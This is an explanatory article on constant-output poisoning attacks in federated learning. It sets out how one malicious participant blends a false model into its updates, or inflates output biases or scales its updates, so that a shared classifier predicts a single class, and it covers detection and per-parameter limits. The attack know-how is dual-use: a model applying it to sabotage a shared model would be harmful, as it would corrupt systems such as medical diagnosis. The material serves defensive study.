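# Constant-output attacks on federated learning: how one agent can make a shared classifier always predict the same class

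## Federated averaging and what a constant-output attack is

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners. Each participant, or *agent*, trains the model on its own private data and sends the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a server called the *coordinating node*. The server combines the parameters from all the agents and returns a single shared model, the *global model*. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word improves with everything people type, but that includes passwords, which few would want to upload. Hospitals and banks have the same problem with records they are not allowed to share.

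The coordinating node has no access to an agent's data or training process, so it accepts the agent's parameters without checking how they were produced. In a *constant-output attack*, a malicious agent (one that does not follow the protocol) exploits this to steer the global model towards predicting the same class for every input. After a successful attack, for example, a digit classifier returns 9 for every image.

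### One round of training

Suppose N agents take part, and write W for the full list of the model's parameters. Agent k has a loss Fₖ(W), which measures how badly the model does on that agent's own examples. Together the agents look for the W that minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

F(W) = Σₖ pₖ Fₖ(W), where the weights pₖ add up to 1.

McMahan and colleagues set pₖ to agent k's share of all the training examples. Equal weights, pₖ = 1/N, are also common. Training then proceeds in rounds, and round t has four steps:

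1. The coordinating node sends the current global model, W(t − 1), to the agents, or to a random selection of them if there are many.
2. Each agent starts from W(t − 1) and trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in that direction. The *step size* sets how far. An agent with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 such steps.
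3. Agent k sends the resulting parameters, Wₖ(t), to the coordinating node.
4. The coordinating node computes the weighted mean, W(t) = Σₖ pₖ Wₖ(t), and the next round starts from there.

Step 4 is *federated averaging*. The formula accepts any Wₖ(t) of the right length, whether or not it came out of training.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers, training each network on a different 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on the second result, since every agent begins the round from the same global model. An attacker who blends in a model prepared elsewhere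 cannot rely on it, so a partly successful attack may produce a model that performs poorly without favouring the attacker's class.

### From scores to a class

A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class. For class c the score is

s(c) = w(c)·h + b(c),

where h is the list of features that the earlier layers have extracted from the input, w(c) holds the weights that class c gives to those features, and b(c) is the *output-layer bias*, a number that the layer adds whatever the input is. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

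P(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j)).

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest score. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to the bias of the third class changes the probabilities to about 5%, 2% and 94%, even though the input and the features the network extracts from it stay the same.

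A constant-output model can have almost the same parameters as a working one. The larger of the two digit networks that McMahan and colleagues used has 1,663,370 parameters, of which ten are output biases. If no other digit ever outscores 9 by more than 20, adding 21 to the output bias for 9 makes the network always predict 9, without changing any other parameter. An attacker could instead train a network from scratch on images that are all labelled 9. That network would behave the same way, but it would differ from the working one in many parameters.

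Ordinary training also moves the biases. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of P(c), the probability that the model gives to an example's label c. A training step on that example raises the bias b(c) in proportion to 1 − P(c) and lowers each other bias b(j) in proportion to P(j). An agent whose examples are all labelled 9 therefore raises the bias for 9 at every step, whether the labels are false or the agent is honest and has only nines.

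### The attack and its relatives

Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa (2023), in *Mitigating Data Injection Attacks on Federated Learning*, study constant output as one of several *data injection attacks*, in which someone who controls certain agents manipulates the joint training. Their conference slides of the same title (Shalom, Leshem and Bajwa, 2024) define the attack as one in which "the malicious model constantly outputs the same label." That label is the *target class*, which is 9 in their handwritten-digit example. In a second example, the classifier diagnoses patients from heart recordings, and the attacker wants it to diagnose every patient with supraventricular tachyarrhythmia, an abnormally fast rhythm that starts in the upper part of the heart.

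Three other attacks come up constantly in the same literature, and they differ from this one mainly in what the finished model does.

| Attack | What the global model does if the attack succeeds | How visible the damage is |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Makes errors without a pattern, or never settles during training | Accuracy drops across the board |
| Label flipping | Confuses the classes whose labels the attacker swapped | Clear in those classes; the others may look normal |
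| Backdoor | Works normally except on inputs that contain a trigger | Almost invisible on ordinary test data |
| Constant output | Predicts the target class for every input | Perfect accuracy on one class, zero on all the others |

Random parameters are the crudest of these attacks. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, report that randomly replaced or reversed training signals lie so far from the honest ones that aggregation rules built to resist bad agents easily find and remove them. However, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Krum Federated Chain (KFC)*, warn that it can be hard to tell such an attacker from an honest agent with very unusual data. Label flipping takes the least skill because, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) points out, the attacker works on the labels and needs no knowledge of the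 model. A backdoor takes more care. In an example from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds, and can later get any green car classified as a bird by adding the mark.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* separates *untargeted* attacks, which aim to reduce overall accuracy, from *targeted* or backdoor attacks, which change the model's behaviour on a minority of inputs and keep overall accuracy high. A constant-output attack has features of both: it has a chosen class, like a backdoor, and ruins overall accuracy, like an untargeted attack. Shalom and colleagues list it under backdoors. This is consistent with the definition given by García-Márquez and colleagues, in which a backdoored model follows the attacker's function on a set of trigger inputs and the correct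 function everywhere else. A constant-output model is the case where the trigger set contains every possible input. But most defences against backdoors assume that the model still works on ordinary data, which a constant-output model does not.

### Two routes to the same model

An attacker can pursue a constant output through either *data poisoning* or *model poisoning*. In data poisoning, the malicious agent relabels its own examples with the target class, trains exactly as the protocol prescribes, and sends the resulting parameters. In model poisoning, the agent sends parameters that honest training on its data would not have produced. In the simplest version, it skips training and sends a *false model*, the parameters of a constant-output model that it prepared in advance.

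Model poisoning gives the attacker more freedom than false labels because the agent can send any parameters it likes. An agent that trains on false labels still starts each round from the global model and can move only as far as its training steps carry it. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, found false labels ineffective in federated training even when an agent had about as many mislabelled examples as the agents had ordinary ones. Their attacker wanted to change the model's answer on only a few selected inputs, though, so the result does not directly apply to an attacker who relabels everything. Shalom and colleagues' attacker uses model poisoning, but blends honest training with the false model, in proportions that shift over time, to stand out less.

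The attack route also matters when investigating who is to blame for an incident. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classifies model poisoning as an attack by insiders and data poisoning as an attack by either insiders or outsiders. An intruder who can edit the labels in a hospital's database does not need to join the federation, because the hospital will follow the protocol, train on the altered labels and send the resulting parameters under its own name.

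### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in Shalom and colleagues' work is a legitimate participant. Like every agent, it receives the global model in each round and decides what to send back. It cannot see the other agents' data or change how the coordinating node computes the average. Fewer than N/2 of the N agents are malicious, and in most of the analysis only one is.

Bhagoji and colleagues showed that these modest powers can be enough. Their attacker controlled one agent out of ten and could not see what the others would send. By multiplying its contribution by ten, that agent got the global model to misclassify a chosen picture with high confidence after three rounds.

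How much one malicious participant can affect the shared model depends heavily on the size of the federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* contrasts two settings. In the first, training runs across hundreds of millions of phones, and the coordinating node samples a few thousand per round and may never pick the same phone twice. In the second, a small number of organisations train together, and most of them take part in every round. One malicious phone may be insignificant, but one malicious member of a five-hospital consortium supplies a fifth of every average.

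A minority of agents can also hold half or more of the weight. If pₖ depends on how many examples an agent has, the coordinating node usually has to rely on the number the agent reports. P V and colleagues describe participants who train on a small dataset and pretend it is large to collect a bigger reward. The same lie would give a malicious agent more weight in the average. Equal weights, or a cap on any one agent's weight, remove this vulnerability.

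Authentication and encryption do not help much against such an attacker. Authentication establishes which agent sent a message, and encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering it on its way, but this attacker is an agent with valid credentials that writes the message itself. Some encryption makes defense harder, since secure aggregation hides each agent's parameters from the coordinating node and reveals only their sum. Secure hardware that proves which program an agent ran would help more, because it could rule out a false model sent in place of a trained one. The agent could still supply false labels, though, and a certified training program would learn from them.

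### What the damage looks like, and to whom

Digit classifiers are usually tested on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. git-disl's *mnist datasets*, a page of statistics on the collection, lists 1,009 nines among the 10,000 test images. A model that always predicts 9 is therefore wrong on the other 8,991, an error rate of 89.9%. The rate varies little with the target class, from 88.7% for the most common digit, 1, to 91.1% for the rarest, 5.

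Counting the model's predictions by class identifies the attack, because all 10,000 fall on one digit. An error rate near 90% is not enough, since a model that picked digits at random would also be wrong about 90% of the time. The count requires a reasonably varied set of inputs but not correct labels.

A constant-output attack on MNIST is easy to detect from the error rate because the ten classes are nearly equal in size. Suppose instead that 95% of the heartbeats in a medical dataset are normal, and that the attacker's target class is "normal". The ruined model would have an error rate of 5%, which could pass for good performance, but it would miss every abnormal heartbeat. When class sizes are very unequal, measuring accuracy separately for each class is a better way to detect the attack.

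The coordinating node is best placed to detect an attack in progress because, without secure aggregation, it receives each agent's parameters separately in every round. Bhagoji and colleagues describe two checks it could make: whether an agent's contribution would lower the model's accuracy on test examples, and whether it differs statistically from the other agents' contributions. Standard federated learning includes neither check. The first also requires labelled examples, which the coordinating node often lacks because federated learning is designed to leave the data with the agents.

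An honest agent has labelled data, but it usually sees only the global model, which already combines everyone's contributions. It may find that the model has become bad at recognising its examples, but it cannot tell which agent is responsible or whether there is an attacker at all. If most of its examples belong to the target class, the model may appear to perform very well.

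## How far one agent can move the shared model

If N agents are weighted equally, an agent that sends a false model contributes 1/N of the average in that round, which is a fifth with five agents and a twentieth with twenty. These contributions add up because each round starts from a global model that already contains the earlier ones, but honest training removes part of the displacement in every round. To estimate how far the agent can move the model, a defender has to compare the two effects.

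### Blending honest training with a false model

Shalom and colleagues describe the attacker's message with one formula. In round t, malicious agent a sends

Wₐ(t) = g(t) H(t) + (1 − g(t)) M.

H(t) stands for honest training: the parameters that the agent would have sent if it had trained the current global model on correct data. M is the false model. The *mixing weight* g(t) is the share of honest training in the message, and it has to meet three conditions:

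- It always lies between 0 and 1.
- It starts at 1, so that the first message is entirely honest, and never rises from one round to the next.
- It approaches 0 as training goes on, so that the messages approach the false model.

The agent can postpone the attack indefinitely by keeping g(t) at 1. Blending makes the attack harder to spot, because the agent's parameters differ from honest ones by only a fraction of the distance to the false model. The formula works with any network design or loss function.

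If all N agents have equal weight, the false model's share of the average in round t is (1 − g(t))/N. Shalom and colleagues use g(t) = 1/√(t + 1) in their experiments. At t = 3, g = 0.5, so the false model makes up half of the malicious agent's message. Its share of the average is then 10% with 5 agents and 2.5% with 20. By t = 99, g has fallen to 0.1 and the shares are 18% and 4.5%, close to their limits of 20% and 5%.

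### A one-parameter estimate

A share of 2.5% in one round can still matter over many rounds. The following calculation illustrates this with a model that has a single parameter, w. It is not a published result.

Suppose that the best value for the honest agents is 0 and that the false model has the value 1. One round of local training multiplies the distance from 0 by r, a number between 0 and 1. With r = 0.9, honest training removes 10% of any displacement per round, and with r = 0.5 it removes half. If the global model is at w, each of the N − 1 honest agents sends rw, and the malicious agent sends g·rw + (1 − g). The average is

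w_new = [(N − 1 + g) r w + (1 − g)] / N.

If g stays constant, the model stops moving when w_new equals w, which happens at the resting point

w* = (1 − g) / (N − (N − 1 + g) r).

The table gives the resting point for an attacker that sends the pure false model (g = 0).

| Distance left after one round of honest training (r) | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
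| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 20 agents and r = 0.9, the attacker supplies 5% of every average but moves the model 34% of the way. When g = 0, the formula can be written as 1/(1 + (N − 1)(1 − r)). Each of the N − 1 honest agents removes a fraction 1 − r of the displacement, and the model settles halfway when these fractions add up to 1. For that to happen, each honest agent must remove about 5% of the displacement in a group of 20, or about 1% in a group of 100.

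As r approaches 1, the resting point approaches 1 for any number of agents and any g below 1, so more blending does not prevent this. At lower r, more blending weakens the attack, but less than proportionally. For example, with r = 0.9 and g = 0.5, the resting point is 0.53 for 5 agents and 0.20 for 20.

A large federation mainly slows the attacker down. If honest training removes nothing (r = 1), each round closes a fraction (1 − g)/N of the remaining distance. An attacker with g = 0 halves the distance in about 3 rounds with 5 agents, 14 with 20 and 69 with 100. An attacker with g = 0.9 needs about 34 rounds with 5 agents and 138 with 20. If a million phones all took part in every round, one phone with g = 0 would need nearly 700,000 rounds to halve the distance, so the resting point doesn't matter in practice at that size.

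For unequal weights, let p be the malicious agent's weight. The resting point for g = 0 is then p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − r)). The weights of colluding agents add, so two out of five equally weighted agents have p = 0.4 and, with r = 0.9, move the model 87% of the way. A defender should set p to the largest weight that any agent or plausible group of colluding agents could obtain.

### Why late training is more exposed

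The value of r depends on the step size and on how many steps the honest agents take per round. If the loss is a parabola with curvature c, one step of size η multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − ηc, and K steps multiply it by (1 − ηc)^K. With ηc = 0.01 and ten steps per round, r is about 0.90. Dividing the step size by ten raises r to 0.99, which, with 20 agents, moves the resting point from about a third to 0.84.

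Many training schedules reduce the step size towards the end so that the model settles down. By then, the honest agents correct the model least, g(t) has fallen, and the attacker sends an almost pure false model. An attacker that behaves honestly until this stage therefore loses little by waiting. An operator who sees the model behaving strangely and lowers the step size as a precaution could also make the attack more effective.

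Confidence has a similar effect, even when the step size stays the same. The less probable a wrong class is, the less training corrects its bias. If the correct class leads by 10 points, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.00005. An attacker that raises the runner-up's bias by 5 increases this to only about 0.007, so honest training barely corrects the bias until the lead is almost gone. A well-trained classifier can therefore have an r very close to 1 for small displacements.

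The coordinating node can measure r by taking two copies of the global model, moving one slightly towards a constant-output model, and having a trusted agent train both for one round on the same batches. The fraction of the gap between the copies that remains after training is r in that direction. It makes sense to use the step size planned for the last rounds and to repeat the measurement with larger displacements, since r may differ a lot depending on the size of the displacement.

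### The convergence theorems

The attacker wins completely as r approaches 1, and a series of theorems about *stubborn agents* gives a similar result. These agents keep sending their own value and ignore what the others send. Most of these theorems concern networks without a coordinating node, in which agents exchange values with their neighbours. Federated averaging is simpler because, in effect, every agent hears from every other agent in each round.

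Gentz, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Data injection attacks in randomized gossiping*, treat a case without any training. Each sensor in a network holds a number. A random sensor repeatedly picks a neighbour, and both replace their numbers with the mean of the two. If every sensor follows this rule, called *gossip averaging*, all the numbers converge to the average of the starting values. A stubborn agent instead always reports its target plus random noise that fades over time. It adds the noise because neighbours would easily notice a number that never changed.

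Gentz and colleagues prove that the honest sensors' expected values converge to the attacker's target. In their proof, D is the matrix of weights that honest sensors give one another. At least one honest sensor also gives some weight to the attacker, so its weights in D add up to less than 1. Because the honest sensors are all connected, this shortfall eventually affects every one of them, and D^t shrinks to zero as t grows. The starting values affect the result at time t only through D^t, so their influence also shrinks to zero, and the weight they lose goes to the target. In federated averaging with one attacker, the counterpart of D is the single number (N − 1)/N, which gives the one-parameter model with r = 1 and g = 0.

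The theorem assumes that the attacker has contact with at least one honest sensor and that the honest sensors are connected among themselves. If there are several attackers, they also have to agree on a target, or the network will almost surely never settle. In a simulation in *Detection of data injection attacks in decentralized learning* (Gentz, Wai and colleagues, 2018), one malicious agent among nine pulls all the others from the true average of 0.5 to its target of 0.

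*Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) adds training. Each honest agent takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values, then takes a step that lowers its own loss. One stubborn agent keeps its value fixed. If it has a path to every other agent and the step sizes shrink to zero, all the honest agents converge to its value.

The proof relies on the stubborn agent giving weight only to itself, while all the others give it weight directly or through a chain of neighbours. Repeated averaging therefore puts all the long-run weight on the stubborn agent's value. Training steps push the honest agents away from that value, but later averaging erases each push, and the new pushes keep getting smaller. This requires an upper bound on the gradients (the slopes of the losses, which determine how large a training step is for a given step size).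 Sundaram and Gharesifard also assume that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and that the agents are learning a single number.

In the same setting without an attacker, the standard guarantee that the agents find the honest optimum requires step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/t. Such step sizes must shrink to zero, which also guarantees that a stubborn agent succeeds.

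*Data Injection Attack on Decentralized Optimization* (Wu, Wai and colleagues, 2018) extends the theorem to models with many parameters and to networks whose connections change over time. The extended theorem does not require convex losses, but it still assumes bounded gradients and a step size that goes to zero. The proof tracks the largest distance between any honest agent and the target. Over a block of rounds long enough for the attacker's influence to reach every agent, averaging shrinks this distance by at least a fixed factor. Training and the attacker's noise can increase it by at most an amount that goes to zero, so the distance goes to zero as well.

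These attackers send their target from the start. Shalom, Leshem and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Data Injection Attacks on Decentralized Statistical Estimation*, introduced the blended version and proved that it also brings the network to the attacker's target. The network first settles away from the target, then drifts towards it. The proof bounds the attacker's own distance from the target by g(t) times a bounded quantity, plus noise that dies away. As g(t) goes to zero, the blending agent becomes a stubborn one with a vanishing disturbance.

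Shalom and colleagues then cite the gossip theorem for the effect on the honest agents, but that theorem does not include training. The theorem of Wu and colleagues fits better because it covers both the training steps and an attacker whose messages only approach the target. The follow-up by Shalom, Leshem and Scaglione (2019), *Localization of Data Injection Attacks on Distributed M-Estimation*, states the bounded-gradient assumption explicitly and places no condition on how fast g(t) approaches zero. An attacker's messages can therefore approach the target as slowly as it likes, provided that training lasts long enough.

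None of these theorems covers a neural network trained with a fixed step size, which is a common case in practice. They also describe what happens after infinitely many rounds. However, the inequality behind Wu and colleagues' proof leads to a bound for fixed step sizes too, although they do not state it. Suppose that a round of honest training never moves the parameters by more than a distance s, and let D be the distance between the global model and the false model. If one of N equally weighted agents always sends the false model, then

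D_new ≤ ((N − 1)/N) × (D + s),

and in the long run D is at most (N − 1)s. This holds for any kind of model. With 20 agents and s = 0.1, for example, the global model ends up within 1.9 of the false model. If the two were 10 apart to begin with, the attacker has closed at least four fifths of the distance. With s = 1 the bound is 19, which guarantees the attacker nothing.

This bound is difficult to use because s has to hold for training that starts from the damaged model. Honest agents may take much larger steps from that model than in an ordinary late round, so a value of s taken from normal operation can overstate the attack's strength.

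### A constant output well before the false model

The distance to the false model measures the damage only indirectly, because a large enough output bias for one class already makes the classifier always predict that class.

Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019) show in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* that raising the output bias of a wrong class changes the answer for a given input exactly when the increase exceeds the gap between the correct class's score and the wrong class's score. To make the output constant, the increase has to exceed the largest such gap over all inputs. Attackers who tamper with the memory of a finished network use the same weakness. In the *single bias attack*, described in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), they increase only the output bias of the class they want the network to predict.

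Suppose, as in the digit example, that no other class ever outscores 9 by more than 20, and that the attacker's false model is a copy of the honest model with the bias for 9 raised by 100. The global model will then always predict 9 if it moves a little over a fifth of the way from the honest model to the false one. By the one-parameter estimate, one attacker among 20 can move it that far with r = 0.9 but not with r = 0.5, where the resting point is 0.10. But the attacker could instead raise the bias by 250, so that moving a tenth of the way would add 25 to the global model's bias for 9, which is enough.

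The one-parameter estimate may even be too favourable to the defender, since it assumes that honest training corrects the model more strongly the further it has moved, whereas the correction to an output bias is limited. If all classes are equally common, a step of plain gradient descent reduces the lead of 9's bias over another class's bias by at most the step size η on average, however large the lead is. With η = 0.01 and 240 steps per round, that is at most 2.4 per round. By the same reasoning as for the bound above, an attacker among 20 agents can hold the lead at 21 with a false model whose lead is 21 + 19 × 2.4, or about 67. This calculation leaves out the changes honest agents make to the weights of the last layer and earlier layers, so a real attacker would need a larger margin.

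Averaging can also weaken the part of the scores that depends on the input. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks on the straight line between a random starting point and the trained result. At a fraction α of the way, the output biases have reached α times their final values. The signal from the input passes through every layer, so in a network with L layers it has reached only about α^L of its final strength. With four layers and α = 0.3, the biases are at 30% and the signal is below 1%. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the starting values are small and one class has the largest output bias after training, the network predicts that class for every input along a stretch of the line.

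Their line starts from a nearly blank network rather than a working one, as an attack would, but similar arithmetic applies if the attacker's false model is nearly blank, with every parameter at zero except the output bias for 9. In a four-layer network with negligible biases and the common ReLU function (which replaces negative values with zero) between layers, a resting point of 0.34 shrinks each layer's weights to about 66% of their honest values. The four layers together then keep about 19% of the signal, so a score gap of 20 shrinks to less than 4. A bias of 12 in the false model adds about 4 to the global model's score for 9, which is enough to make it always predict 9.

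Averaging unrelated networks may produce a poor classifier with no preferred class. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a false model whose effect survives averaging. An output bias survives because it is added directly to a class's score.

Keeping the honest parameters small does not by itself prevent the attack. Alam and colleagues trained a small network to carry out one step of AES encryption, with a penalty on large parameters, and found that no fault in a single bias changed the network's answers. They tested every faulty value a parameter could take, but their network stored parameters as integers. A malicious agent in a federation can send a far larger number unless the coordinating node refuses it.

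### Taking over in one round, and what gives it away

An agent that may send numbers of any size does not need many rounds. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no linear rule for combining messages can withstand even one sender that behaves arbitrarily. A linear rule multiplies each agent's vector Vᵢ by a fixed weight λᵢ, which is not zero, and adds up the results. Plain and weighted averages are both linear rules. Whatever result U the attacker wants, it can send

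V_N = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λ_{N−1}V_{N−1}) / λ_N.

When the coordinating node multiplies the attacker's submission by λ_N and adds the other terms, everything cancels except U. Blanchard and colleagues state the result for gradients, but the algebra is the same for model parameters. Changing the weights prevents this only if the attacker's weight is set to zero, and the coordinating node would have to know which agent is the attacker to do that.

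The proof assumes that the attacker knows what all the other agents are sending, but an ordinary participant does not. This matters less late in training, because honest agents then return something close to the global model they have just received. The attacker can use that model in place of their messages, multiply the change it wants by N, and miss its goal only by the average of the honest updates. The agent that multiplied its contribution by ten in a group of ten used nearly the same method. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes MPAF, an attack that also sends a scaled-up difference between a chosen model and the current global model.

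The scaling makes this version detectable. To raise a bias in the global model by 21 in one round, one of 20 agents has to send a bias about 420 higher, while honest agents change it very little late in training. A coordinating node that sees the individual messages can catch this with a simple limit on the size of the changes.

The limit should apply to the change in each parameter since the last global model, because the length of the whole parameter vector can hide a large change in one parameter. For example, if the digit network's 1,663,370 parameters have a typical size of 0.03, the whole vector has a length of about 39. A blended message that raises one output bias from near zero to 20 increases that length only to about 44, even though the bias has changed by more than 600 times the typical parameter size.

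Such a limit forces the attacker back to the slow version. If no agent may change a parameter by more than R per round, one malicious agent can move the average by at most R/N per round. With R = 1 and 20 agents, it needs at least 420 rounds to raise a bias by 21, even if the honest agents do nothing. It makes no progress once each honest agent pulls the bias back by more than R/(N − 1), or about 0.05, per round. A fixed limit therefore protects least when the step size is too small for honest agents to correct by that much, so the operator has to tighten the limit as the step size falls.

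## What the attack did in experiments

Shalom and colleagues tried the constant-output attack on handwritten digits, pictures of traffic lights and heart recordings, and it worked on all three when there was no defence. Each experiment had one malicious agent with the mixing weight g(t) = 1/√(t + 1), and they ran 100 repetitions with random divisions of the data. They published the results mostly as curves of the error rate during training and gave no table of final values.

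### Handwritten digits

The digit experiments date from 2023. The network had two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns anywhere in an image, followed by two ordinary layers that turn those patterns into ten scores. The layer sizes add up to about 1.2 million parameters. The agents received equal random shares of the 60,000 MNIST training images, so the data were i.i.d. Groups of 5, 10 and 20 agents had 12,000, 6,000 and 3,000 images per agent, respectively. One agent in each group was malicious, and its target class was 9.

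The attack took longer when there were more honest agents, but it succeeded even against 19. The evidence is strongest for the smallest group, 5 agents, because those curves summarise 100 runs and show the spread between them. The comparison of group sizes comes from a single experiment.

The one-parameter estimate from the previous section gives a rough idea of the attack's speed. If honest training undid none of the attack's effect, this mixing weight would bring the global model halfway to the false model by round 7 with 5 agents, round 12 with 10 and round 21 with 20. In practice, honest training slows the attack by an amount that depends on the step size, but the model may start to predict only nines well before the halfway point.

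The attacker started almost immediately, and its message was already 29% false model at t = 1. At that stage the honest agents were still learning the digits and correcting large errors. If the attacker had waited until the end of training, the honest agents would probably have counteracted it less, so the experiment does not show the attack at its strongest.

Shalom and colleagues also ran a label-flipping attack with the same network and data. Their false model replaced each digit with a different one (for example, 0 became 3, 1 became 4 and 2 became 7), and no two digits shared a replacement. Complete success would give an error rate of 100%, compared with 89.9% for a model that always predicts 9. The predictions would still be spread almost evenly over the ten digits, so counting them by class would not reveal the attack, as it would for a constant output. To measure the attack's success,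 they had to count how many images received the intended wrong label.

### Traffic lights

The traffic-light experiment shows more clearly what the ruined model did, because Shalom and colleagues published a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model predicts each class for each true class. They used 36,534 pictures of traffic lights from videos recorded in San Diego and merged the seven original labels into "go", "stop" and "warning". Four honest agents and one malicious agent trained the same type of network as for the digits, and the target class was "stop".

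About 58% of the pictures show "stop", so a model that always predicts "stop" is wrong only about 42% of the time. An operator who saw only this error rate might conclude that training had gone badly and look for a fault in the data or the step size.

Another experiment in the same setting used a label-flipping attack that only turned "go" into "stop". Without a defence, the model classified the "go" pictures as "stop" and still recognised "warning". If the model is otherwise accurate, the error rates of the two attacks differ only by the share of "warning" pictures, which may be small. The "warning" row of the confusion matrix distinguishes the two attacks, because a constant-output model gets every one of those pictures wrong.

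### Heart recordings

In the third experiment, Shalom and colleagues used the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia dataset, which contains heart recordings from 48 people. Four honest agents and one malicious agent trained a classifier with 17 classes. The target class was supraventricular tachyarrhythmia, the fast heart rhythm mentioned earlier.

The data were not i.i.d., because each honest agent had recordings from different patients. The slides give ten patients per agent, but a longer manuscript by Shalom and colleagues gives 12, which would include all 48 patients. In that case, the agents must have trained on other recordings from the test patients, which may make the undamaged model look better than it would on new patients but does not cast doubt on the attack itself.

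Shalom and colleagues trained a network with about 81,000 parameters on 800 recordings and tested it on 200. Without a defence, the attack took effect only after some time, and they report that their detector caught it long before then. They also trained the model without an attacker, which rules out differences between patients as the cause of the damage. If all 17 classes were equally common, a model that always gave the same diagnosis would be wrong on 94% of recordings.

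These agents had different patients, but each could still have examples of all 17 classes. Hospitals that specialise in different diseases would differ much more. The manuscript includes a digit experiment with that kind of label skew, in which each of five honest agents had only four of the ten digits. However, Shalom and colleagues report it only with no attacker and with the detector on, so it does not show how much damage an undefended attack would do.

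### Settings that could change the outcome

To apply these results to another federation, a defender would need to know how strongly the honest agents pulled the model back. Shalom and colleagues state only that each agent takes one or more training steps per round, and do not give the step size. The success against 19 honest agents could therefore mean that the attack overcomes strong correction, or that the correction was weak. The one-parameter estimate gives very different resting points for these two cases.

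Shalom and colleagues say the false model was trained in advance, but not whether it started from the same parameters as the honest model. If the starting parameters differed, the average of the two models may have had no preferred class for part of the attack, and an attacker that edits output biases instead of training a false model may need fewer rounds.

In these experiments, the malicious agent contributed to every round. If the coordinating node instead picked a random tenth of the agents each round, a lone attacker would take part in one round in ten on average, with ten times its usual weight, so its average weight across rounds would stay the same. But honest agents would have several rounds to repair the damage from each malicious update. If they learned quickly, the damage would fade between attacks, and the final model would depend on whether the attacker took part shortly before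 training ended. If they barely changed the model, the malicious updates would add up almost as before.

Larger networks could be easier or harder to attack. In a deeper network, averaging with a nearly blank false model weakens the signal from the input more, but many modern networks contain normalisation layers that restore the signal's strength. Some large models also have no output biases, so an attacker would have to change the weights of the last layer instead. The digit and heart networks are too small to show whether size helps or hinders the attack.

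More recent evidence supports the concern about late attacks. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) varied the rounds in which malicious agents were active, for models ranging from logistic regression to several kinds of neural network. The attacks did the most harm when the agents were active throughout training or in the later rounds. None of the attacks aimed for a single class. In the one closest to label flipping, malicious agents replaced a share of their labels with the next class in the list. The effect of timing therefore does not seem to depend on the kind of false model, although a direct test with a constant-output attack would be more convincing.

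### Steering towards a class without data

An attacker can push a model towards one class without real examples. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack whose malicious agents had no training data and could not see the honest agents' messages. In the DFA-G variant, the attacker generates images that the current global model does not assign to a chosen class, labels them all with that class and trains on them. It also limits how far its parameters move, to resemble an honest agent.

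The federation had 100 agents, 20 of them malicious, and the coordinating node picked ten agents at random in each round. The honest agents' data had label skew. Every attacked run used one of four robust aggregation rules, which are harder to attack than plain averaging.

| Dataset | Accuracy with no attack and no defence | Highest accuracy under DFA-G, across the four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 82% | 51.3% to 64.3% |
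| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 50% | 12.5% to 24.4% |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 86% | 26.4% to 65.1% |

Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten equally common classes, so a constant-output model would be 10% accurate on them. Only the lowest CIFAR-10 result comes close to that. In most of the other runs, the global model was still useful for some inputs, at least when it was most accurate. Huang and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached during each run, so the final models may have been worse.

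Some of the loss also comes from the defences. Huang and colleagues compare each attacked run with a run that has neither attack nor defence, and they note that median aggregation performs badly on CIFAR-10 with label skew even without an attack. The drop from 50% to 23.8% under median aggregation therefore overstates the attacker's contribution.

The experiments also included a more obvious method, relabelling real images with the chosen class, which is the data-poisoning version of a constant-output attack. It did less damage than the generated images. Any participant that receives the global model can use it to make training material, so an organisation cannot assume that it is safe because outsiders lack medical or financial records like its own.

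DFA-G was weak in the first rounds, when the global model was too poor to guide image generation, and became more effective as the model improved. This is another reason to expect attacks to do more damage late in training, besides the smaller corrections that honest agents make by then.

### Pushes that add up and pushes that cancel

The constant-output attacker pulls the shared model towards the same false model in every round. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) gives evidence that this consistency matters. Its attack, PoisonedFL, has no target class. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and the malicious agents keep those directions until training ends, changing only the size of the push.

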